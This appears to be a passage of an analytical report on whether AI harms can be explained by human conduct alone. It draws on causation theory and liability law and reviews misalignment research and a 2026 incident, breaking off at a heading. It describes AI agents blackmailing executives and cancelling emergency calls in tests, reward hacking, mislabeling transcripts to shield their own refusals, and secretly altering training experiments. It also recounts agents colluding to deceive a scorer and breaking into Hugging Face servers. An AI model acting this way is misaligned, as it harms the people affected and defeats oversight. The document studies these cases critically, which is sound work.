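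People still like to name one cause, and *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), works out what they might mean. Suppose investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short circuit, the inflammable material nearby and the lack of a well-placed sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, that the other conditions would not have produced it without the short circuit, and that no other sufficient set was present. They don't mean that the short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight, or that it was sufficient by itself, since the fire also depended on the other conditions.

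Let P be the fire, A the short circuit, X the other conditions that together with A were enough to start it, and Y any other set of conditions that would start a fire. P happens if and only if (A and X) or Y happens, and neither A nor X is enough alone. Mackie called A an inus condition, from the initials of "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

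The inflammable material also satisfies this definition, so the definition alone doesn't explain why the investigators single out the short circuit. Mackie explained it with the causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. A person who asks what causes influenza may want to know what separates people who catch it from people who don't, and the virus is a large part of the answer. A doctor who asks why only some of the people exposed to the virus fell ill takes the virus for granted and looks for something else.

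People may disagree about premise 1 partly because they use different causal fields, and both sides can be right about the same incident. A critic who compares companies using the same unreliable agent will find that the careful ones had no trouble, and will blame careless deployment. A researcher who compares several models with the same access and instructions will find that only some of them did damage, and will blame the model.

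### A purchasing agent with a savings target

Suppose a company runs forty care homes and its owners demand lower costs. The company licenses a purchasing agent and gives it a target of cutting spending on supplies by 12 percent this quarter. To save time, the company also lets the agent cancel any order without approval. The purchasing manager tells the agent to keep every order marked essential. By the last week, the agent has saved 9 percent by dropping duplicate orders and finding cheaper suppliers. It then cancels the orders for insulin needles and wound dressings, all marked essential, and reports that it has met the target. Several homes run out nine days later, and two residents end up in hospital.

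Suppose also that repeated trials have shown that the model usually breaks an instruction when it cannot otherwise reach a numerical target. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | What the agent then does | Is the harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: without pressure from its owners, the company asks for 5 percent | Meets the target by dropping duplicates and finding cheaper suppliers | Yes |
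| Access: a manager must approve the cancellation of any essential order | Asks for approval, which the manager refuses | Yes |
| Instruction: the manager repeats the ban in stronger words | Cancels the orders anyway, because the target still outweighs the ban | No |
| Disposition: the developer trains the model to miss a target rather than break an instruction | Stops at 9 percent and reports the shortfall | Yes |

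In Mackie's terms, the high target, the open access and the model's disposition are each a necessary part of one sufficient set of conditions. Y would include other ways the homes could run out, such as a fire at the supplier's warehouse. The stronger instruction fails only because of how this model behaves. The manager's first instruction would have been enough for a model that obeyed prohibitions.

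Each of the three effective changes prevents the whole harm. Crediting each factor with the share of the harm that its removal would prevent therefore gives 100 percent each to the owners' pressure, the open access and the model, or 300 percent in total. Causes of this kind do not divide a harm between them, so a large human share does not imply a small machine share.

Premise 1 can therefore mean two things. The modest claim is that human conduct was among the causes of each documented harm. The much stronger claim is that each harm can be explained without mentioning the machine's behaviour. The care-home case fits only the modest claim. Because the case is invented, it cannot show that any real incident was like it, but it does show that the modest claim does not establish the strong one. A critic who makes the strong claim has to argue, incident by incident, that a system with different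 dispositions would have done the same damage. This is easy for the face-recognition software in Williams's case, which pursued no goal, and harder for agents.

As critics can point out, the last row of the table also describes a human failing, because the developer gave the model its disposition. That failing matters for deciding who should pay. But the developer's mistake caused harm through the model's behaviour, just as a careless electrician's mistake could have caused the fire through Mackie's short circuit. A regulator who leaves that behaviour out of the explanation will have little reason to test for it.

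The critics may well have the stronger case on prevention. The company could require approvals tomorrow, whereas retraining a model takes longer and may not work. An approval rule also helps regardless of the model's dispositions, at least until a tired manager with 300 requests a week starts approving them all. But the rule protects only residents of this company's homes, while a better-disposed model would protect the residents of every company that bought it.

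With a small change to the story, the model's disposition is no longer a but-for cause. Suppose the purchasing manager, under the same pressure from the owners, had already decided to cancel the same orders by hand the next morning. The residents would then have gone without needles whatever the agent did. The owners' pressure is still a but-for cause, because it led to both cancellations. Mackie has a similar example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured, so he cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was a but-for cause of the defeat, but the injury was, because it caused both.

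### Accident, misuse and the pressure behind both

Zwetsloot and Dafoe put this kind of pressure at the centre of their criticism of how analysts classify AI risks. Analysts usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, so the remedies are to deter the user or improve the engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would hardly change the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow.

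Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective. It covers both how circumstances shape the way people build and use AI and how AI changes those circumstances. Competition can push competent engineers into dangerous choices, as at Uber. AI can also change the situation of people who never misuse it. If it helped states track one another's missiles and submarines, a government afraid of losing its power to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, even though every system had worked as intended. Within a country, legislatures and courts can relieve some of the competitive pressure with rules that bind every competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were less hopeful about pressure between countries, where no authority stands above the rivals.

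Structural pressure often does its harm through a machine's behaviour, as it does in the care homes. *Thinking About Risks From AI* is therefore weaker support for premise 1 than it can seem, even though that premise already lists corporate incentives among the human causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk and says that one incident can involve both bad incentives and incompetence. It also describes a possible future in which competent people with no ill intent gradually hand control to advanced systems because their competitors are doing the same. Both the incentives and the systems' behaviour once they had control would explain that outcome.

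David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher concerned with human extinction, objects to the terms "accident" and "misuse" for existential risk (x-risk) from AI. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable, and so absolves the people who took it. "Misuse" suggests a villain who gets exactly what he wanted. Krueger expects the danger to come from people who fit neither description. They do not want a catastrophe, but they are selfish enough to accept some chance of one in return for a large personal benefit.

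Some of the replies to Krueger came from people who share his worry. Rohin Shah, whose later taxonomy at Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" sounded more like a claim that nobody in particular had done wrong, and Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wanted to keep some word for a disaster that the people who switched the system on did not want. In his experience, newcomers assume that talk of AI catastrophe is about somebody who wants one, even after he has told them otherwise many times.

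Krueger only partly supports the critics. Like them, he puts human recklessness at the centre, but he adds that calling a catastrophe "structural" does not mean that out-of-control AI played no part. In his account, both can contribute to the same catastrophe.

A comment under the *Clarifications* post suggests borrowing finer distinctions from law. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might follow, fail to foresee it when they should have, or have no way of foreseeing it. If an employee had warned the care-home company about the open account, the company's conduct would count as reckless. If nobody had thought about the account, it would count as negligent. The agent cancels the same orders in both cases, so the company's degree of blame can change without any change in the machine's part in the harm.

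### Whether naming the machine excuses people

Skeptics can accept all of this and still object to saying it in public. If a company can say that the model broke its instructions, people may pay less attention to the owners who demanded the savings and the managers who opened the account. This was DAIR's concern when it complained about language that misattributes agency. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, discusses the problem in *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He grants that attributing intent to models risks absolving the people who built them, but adds that a laboratory can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

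The history of automation supports the skeptics less than they might expect. Elish, an anthropologist, studied how the public understood several well-known failures and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

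In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. The control room gave them misleading information. It had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator and no indicator for a valve that maintenance staff had wrongly left closed. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and kept the plant running. In a headline, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error.

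Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to monitoring a computer suddenly had to fly by hand. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had not failed, because a certified autopilot only has to give the pilot a specified time to take over. Within days of Herzberg's death, the local police chief similarly told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might be charged.

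In these cases, the belief that the machine had worked properly drew attention away from designers and managers. Elish also describes a case where people blamed the machine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation device, gave several patients massive overdoses. A newspaper headline attributed the overdoses to a computer mistake, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer. A handful of famous accidents cannot show how often people blame the machine rather than a person, and Elish was writing about public perception, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But the accidents do show that blaming a person can protect a machine's maker, and that blaming the machine does not always do so.

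The skeptics could find better support in the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that keep learning in use may leave nobody to blame. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the manual, which tells her what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for a learning machine, because it changes its own rules after the sale and neither party can predict the result.

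Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that keeps adapting to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias thought it unjust to blame a manufacturer who could neither predict nor prevent such behaviour. He also thought that society would not give up these machines, so it would have to face the responsibility gap.

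The two ideas have different implications for the care homes case. Elish's work suggests that the purchasing manager would get the blame, since she wrote the instructions and her name is on the account. The remedy would be to focus instead on the owners and the developer, who had more control. Matthias's argument could also be grounds for excusing the manager, but it would then be grounds for excusing the developer too, who could not have predicted that the agent would cancel those particular orders. This is close to what the skeptics fear, that a serious account of machine behaviour will leave no human responsible.

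Matthias seems to require too much foresight. It was enough that the developer knew, or could have found out, that the model often breaks instructions when it cannot reach a target, even if the developer could not predict which orders the agent would cancel. Matthias dismissed statistics of this sort because they cannot rule out a particular error, but a brewer who knows that one bottle in 10,000 will burst is not excused by not knowing which. The argument also fits a typical language model less well than it fits the lift. Developers usually fix a model's numbers before release, so they can test the version they sell, even if they cannot test it in every situation that an agent will meet. Matthias did not want companies to benefit from the gap. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

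### Liability without intent

Product liability law tests the skeptics' reply in practice, because it can make a company pay for harm its product caused without any finding about what anyone intended. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends this kind of liability to AI. According to the European Parliament, it adds software to the definition of a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* explains that she does not have to prove negligence or fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect.

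A resident of one of the care homes could therefore sue the agent's developer. She would have to show that people are entitled to expect such an agent to obey a ban on cancelling medical supplies, and her best evidence would be the trials that revealed the model's disposition. She would not need to show that the agent had a goal or that the developer was careless. The developer could not reduce what it owed her by arguing that the company should never have opened the account, because the directive does not let a maker pay less when a third party also contributed to the damage. On this point the law already treats a human failing and a machine's behaviour as possible causes of the same harm.

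A maker can be liable for behaviour that this report would call misaligned. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes that manufacturers may be liable even for unexpected harmful behaviour that a product learns after launch. That would cover Matthias's robot pet if it hurt a child. A company also cannot avoid this liability through its terms of use, as OpenAI has tried to do in part in Raine, because the directive does not let a contract exclude or limit liability to injured persons (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

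The directive does not close the gap completely. It covers harm to people but not purely financial loss, so the executive stranded by the lift would get no compensation for a lost deal. It also does not change how the press and prosecutors assign blame, which is where Elish found it being misdirected. And a maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. Published research on misalignment makes the defence harder to use, because a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered a tendency to break instructions if other laboratories had already described it in similar models.

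## What it would mean for a machine to have a goal

A court can make a developer pay for what an agent did without deciding whether the agent had a goal. Premise 2 is that what people do can explain AI's harms without machine goals, so it does depend on whether machines have goals. But arguments about machine goals are often about consciousness, intention or malice instead.

Goal-directed behaviour can occur without consciousness, intention or malice. A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as pain. It has an intention if it means to do what it does, and it shows malice if it means to harm somebody. A patient who wakes up during an operation, unable to move, is conscious but does nothing. The surgeon intends to cut her but bears her no malice. A bean that sprouts in a dark box with a hole at the far end will grow around a cardboard shelf to reach the light, and if someone moves the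 shelf, it grows around the other side. Few people think that beans have experiences, let alone malice. Premise 2 can therefore be false even if a critic is right that a language model feels nothing and wishes nobody ill.

### The intentional stance and a behavioural test

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. People can calculate from its physical make-up, assume it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given what it ought to believe and want. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical one against a chess computer. A player cannot trace millions of calculations, but she can assume that the machine wants to win and will take an undefended queen. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being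 reliably predictable in this way.

Many philosophers reject that last step, but premise 2 needs only the part about prediction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which cites Dennett, also treats talk of goals as useful for explaining and predicting behaviour. Such predictions can fail. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers. Assuming that Hans could count predicted his taps only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to cues that people gave without noticing.

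The behavioural test for a machine goal is to put different obstacles in a system's way and see whether such a prediction holds. Investigators have to keep the instructions fixed, because a system that behaves differently under new instructions may just be following them. They also have to check ability separately, since a system can miss an outcome because it lacks the ability to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* starts with standard capability tests and only then changes the agent's surroundings.

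A thermostat has a goal only in a very thin sense. If it is set to 20 degrees and someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room warms up again. But if someone puts a lamp beside its sensor, the heating stays off while the room cools to 14 degrees, because the thermostat regulates the reading at the sensor rather than the temperature of the room. If someone unplugs the boiler, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal, because it has no other means of reaching its goal.

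A chess program can answer moves that its programmers never considered, and if it loses a rook it looks for another way to win. But it can only respond to obstacles on the board. If its opponent threatens to switch off the computer, the program plays the move it would have played anyway, because its calculations include only the positions of the pieces.

An AI agent has no such boundary, since it can use any command that its software will run. Suppose the agent that had to move customer records without deleting anything gets past the investigator's obstacles and finishes the job in eighteen runs out of twenty. We can then predict its behaviour better by assuming that it steers towards completing the move than by listing its habits. The user asked for the move, so this goal alone is not misalignment. The investigator has to test the forbidden deletion separately. If the agent deletes the old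 table whenever the table blocks the move, and leaves it alone otherwise, then it is using deletion as a means of finishing the job and putting the job above the user's ban.

### Likely text, and where its purpose comes from

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, thinks this way of talking misdescribes how these systems work. In a post about the Hugging Face attack, he argues that a model on its own only produces text, and that the surrounding software, called a harness, carries out the actions. The model's plans are often odd, which Newport attributes to the unpredictability of language models. He calls the idea that a model might develop malicious intent "nonsensical", given its "static architecture".

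Other skeptics say the purpose comes from something people wrote. Platformer quotes one social-media user who said "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action", and another who said the model had learned from hacker stories and science fiction. If either is right, a full explanation of what an agent did seems to lead back to human authors, as premise 2 requires.

The model and the harness do different jobs, as Newport says, but the behavioural test applies to the two together because their combination causes the harm. One can find out what the model contributes by changing only the model. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran twelve models through the same simulated job at an AI laboratory, where the model had to help with a training experiment that it had supposedly objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment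 or its records in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took one covert action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none in 200. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but the harness can hardly explain the difference.

"Static architecture" means that a model's weights do not change while people use it. This may rule out a grudge that grows from one job to the next, but a system can steer toward a goal without changing, as a chess program does during a game. An agent's working text grows with every step, so each new command can depend on what failed before, and the agent can try another route.

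Reinforcement learning also makes it less informative to describe a model as a producer of likely text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training on mathematics and coding in which automatic checkers score the outcome. After enough of this training, the likely text is the kind that earned high scores. Casey Newton makes a similar reply in Platformer. He thinks OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because training had made them pursue objectives and they were going to ever greater lengths to reach them, not because somebody had programmed them to break in. He also thinks that if science fiction about rogue machines makes machines behave that way, people should worry more.

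The objection that the goal came from the prompt is harder to answer. When a company tells an agent to cut costs by 12 percent, the agent gets its goal from the company, and a critic can reasonably say that the company should have worded the instruction better. But the best-known thought experiment about misalignment also involves a goal that came from people. In a version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, a very capable machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the whole Earth into paperclips. People die because their bodies and surroundings contain matter the machine can use to make paperclips, not because it is hostile to them.

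In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the paperclip machine, too, was only doing what somebody told it to do. The skeptics' claims about malice and about the prompt are both true of it, yet it is still misaligned, because whoever wanted paperclips did not want this. The story makes a conceptual point and is not evidence that any real system behaves this way. Alexander accepts that real misalignment would be more complicated.

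Alexander also describes how real systems might acquire goals. Language models at first seemed to make the paperclip story obsolete, since a program that imitates human writing and plays a kind assistant will mostly write kind things. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Alexander co-wrote, had argued that this would not last. Companies want agents that can finish long tasks, so they add training on coding, hacking and games, rewarding success. Alexander expects this to make models tend to succeed at the task at hand, repeat the kinds of action that led to success before, and gain abilities that make success more likely in general. One of his examples is GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5 percent of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded it for using the calculator.

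The calculator case is only a habit by the behavioural test. Adding 1 and 1 brings about no further outcome, and there is no sign that the model would have looked for another calculator if someone had taken this one away. The case does show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. To support Alexander's account of goals, researchers would have to find a system steering towards an unwanted outcome and trace that behaviour to training on task success. Anthropic published two experiments in 2025 that people often cite as evidence of this kind.

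### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 language models as agents that read the email of invented companies. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an extramarital affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. In some versions, the model's instructions also gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. The programmer Simon Willison describes the design and reproduces some of the results in a post of the same name. The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in an overheated server room and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten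 models charted for this scenario cancelled the call in more than half of their runs.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals, and it found that they generally preferred ethical routes when they had any. It knew of no such case in real use. It also warned that the prompts placed the important facts side by side, which may have encouraged the models to use all of them.

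A high rate of blackmail in one scenario is weak evidence about whether the model would steer to the same outcome in others. In a later study by Gomez, cited in Hryszko (2026), *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, blackmail across ten models fell from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent when the models could report their concerns through a channel outside the company's control. That fits a system with a goal, since the channel may have offered another way to reach it. Hryszko's own result fits less well. In 3,000 trials on four models, he changed only how the prompt described the relationship between the model and people, and left the model's goals, instructions and constraints alone. Coercion by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four that coerced often enough to measure a drop, fell from 41.5 percent to 19.0 percent. If a system steered firmly towards its own survival,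 its behavior should not depend so much on how the prompt describes that relationship.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later investigated the cause of this behaviour. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of agents using tools, so when the model worked as an agent it fell back on what it had learned from human writing. It continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, acting as a fictional AI would. The researchers concluded that neither accidental rewards in safety training nor spillover from other training was the main source. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

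This is close to the explanation Platformer's commenter gave, and it counts against using the blackmail study to support Alexander. It helps the skeptics less on premise 2, because a model acting out a story about a scheming machine can still adapt its actions to the obstacles it meets, and the remedy here was to change the model.

Newer models do much better on the original blackmail test. Anthropic says its models have had perfect scores since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the Jerusalem Post. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 stopped blackmailing almost entirely, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers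 suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. It found mostly refusals or unfinished hedging, and concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

The other experiment, reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), did start from training on task success. Anthropic's researchers told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training that contained such loopholes. The models learned to reward hack. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine human oversight in tests unrelated to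 passing code checks, although nobody had trained them to do so.

Hryszko reports that as much as 70 percent of the misalignment remained after standard safety training. Adding a single line to the training prompt that made cheating acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, cut the spread of misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The usual explanation is that human writing links cheating with bad characters, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions picks up other traits of those characters. This is less likely when cheating is permitted, because the model is then following its instructions.

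Jose and Stastny, who worked independently of Anthropic, reproduced the effect in a smaller setting. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. For comparison, they trained other copies on a version of the tasks with these loopholes closed. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two invented company scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone and one where it could frame a colleague. The misalignment score rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. But when the training prompt allowed cheating, the score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

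They also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Once it had learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than the models that were not trained on the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

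Other attempts have had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked with publicly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Replying to a comment on their post, they agreed that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from their trials of inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned to cheat without becoming badly misaligned. The effect therefore seems real but heavily dependent on the model and the training.

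This partly supports Alexander's account, since rewarding success on tasks produced harmful behaviour that the developers had not intended. But if the cause were simply a stronger drive to succeed, permission to cheat should have made little difference, because the models with permission cheated too. The disposition that spread to other situations looks more like a character learned from human writing. Skeptics can rightly point out that people supplied both the writing and the faulty tests, which explains how the disposition arose. But predicting what the model will do next still requires taking that disposition into account.

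### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that studies of this kind support the claims that people base on them. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and criticise research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement when she signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. Their paper appeared in July 2025, after the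 blackmail study, which they criticise by name, and before the study of reward hacking.

Their first criticism is that the research relies on anecdote. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. The blackmail study holds up fairly well against this criticism because it ran each model 100 times and anyone can rerun its code. So does the work on reward hacking, because outsiders have repeated it with several separate training runs for each condition. The blackmail study's 2026 successor is more vulnerable because Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures and then counted how often each one recurred in 20 runs. They warn that the search biases the rates.

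The complaint about missing controls is more serious. Summerfield and colleagues note that many studies give a model two conflicting instructions and then report that it sometimes follows the more sinister one. A model told to recommend one dessert after reading that another was better might waver in the same way without posing any threat. The blackmail study partly addresses this. For its server-room scenario, the researchers excluded any model that cancelled more than 1 percent of emergency calls when it was given no reason to let the executive die. Jose and Stastny used a better control, because their comparison models had the same kind of training but with the loopholes closed so that they couldn't cheat.

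In a still cleaner comparison, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", and the researchers stated in the prompt that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 attempts. When the researchers stated instead that the "compliant" label would have that effect, the error rate fell to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and the labelling rule were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the first condition, with rates between about 1 and 14 percent for the four that the researchers singled out. But the transcripts concerned causes that Claude models tend to defend, such as the welfare of AI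 systems.

This is close to the behavioural test, since the labels shifted in whichever direction would protect the refusals. The researchers then introduced an obstacle, a stricter definition that counted every refusal as non-compliant. Opus 4.8 now gave the correct label 92.2 percent of the time, so any steering did not persist. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7 percent of attempts, but in 75.6 percent it returned no valid label, mostly because it refused. Refusing also keeps the transcript out of the training data, as one would expect if the model had found another route to the same outcome. But the refusals may equally have been open objections, which Anthropic's rules for Claude allow. The stricter definition was also a new instruction, so the obstacle was not the only thing that changed.

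The blackmail study is weakest in its use of a leading scenario. As the study acknowledges, the story closed off other options and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the study shows what models can do but gives little idea of how often they would do it in less contrived circumstances. The later finding that Claude read the prompt as the start of a drama supports this conclusion. The reward-hacking experiments also use invented scenarios to measure misalignment, and Jose and Stastny gave the model hints about how to cheat. But the experiments used the same scenarios to test models that had learned to cheat and models that hadn't. A leading story could raise both groups' misalignment scores, but it would not by itself explain the gap between them.

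Lynch and colleagues tried to make their labelling task less leading by letting the judges decline. Most Claude judges usually declined. Under the original consequence, some still gave the wrong label, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing so in up to 26.7 percent of attempts.

The last criticism is of mentalistic language, such as the blackmail study's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison works well for a chatbot, but less well for an agent, because software carries out the agent's commands and really sends the blackmail email.

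The charge does succeed against claims about motive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran the blackmail scenario on four models that write out their reasoning before they act. They took pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write the rest again 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove and made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that set out the plan made more difference. The models' own words are therefore poor evidence that they blackmailed to survive. Jose and Stastny's models, which praised reward hacking and then became more misaligned than the others, are another reason to distrust what a model writes about itself. The labelling experiment depends less on such words, because it compares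 what the models did when only the stated consequence changed.

All four charges apply with more force to incidents outside the laboratory, the subject of premise 2. Lynch and colleagues describe one in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used graphing library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which they write was meant to coerce him into reversing the decision. This explanation attributes a motive to the agent based on a single event with no control, and the agent's instructions may have led it to attack him. An investigator with the same model, harness and instructions could have the agent submit more code, have the maintainer reject it for different reasons or close the agent's blog, and see whether the agent kept looking for ways to get its code accepted.

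## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, read both ways

The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was a single event that left few records. Investigators had far more records to study after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The outside account is based on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

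### From a hacking test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI system can hack. Each task gives the agent a target program with a known weakness, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the programs that normally detect and block dangerous hacking. It also left out the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its commercial products have. The agents worked in sandboxes without a direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal server that they all shared.

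About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not trained it to comply with every request or built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

Many of the tasks were broken. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. The second figure may be lower because agents sometimes get a flag through another weakness, which produces a correct answer to a task that is impossible as written.

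OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on the shared server, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They put much of their effort into trying to mislead this scorer. Some expected to find information about it at Hugging Face, and when one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of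 Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

As far as the outside investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to beat. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out on the first evening.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert about other activity on its systems.

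### The case that OpenAI was careless

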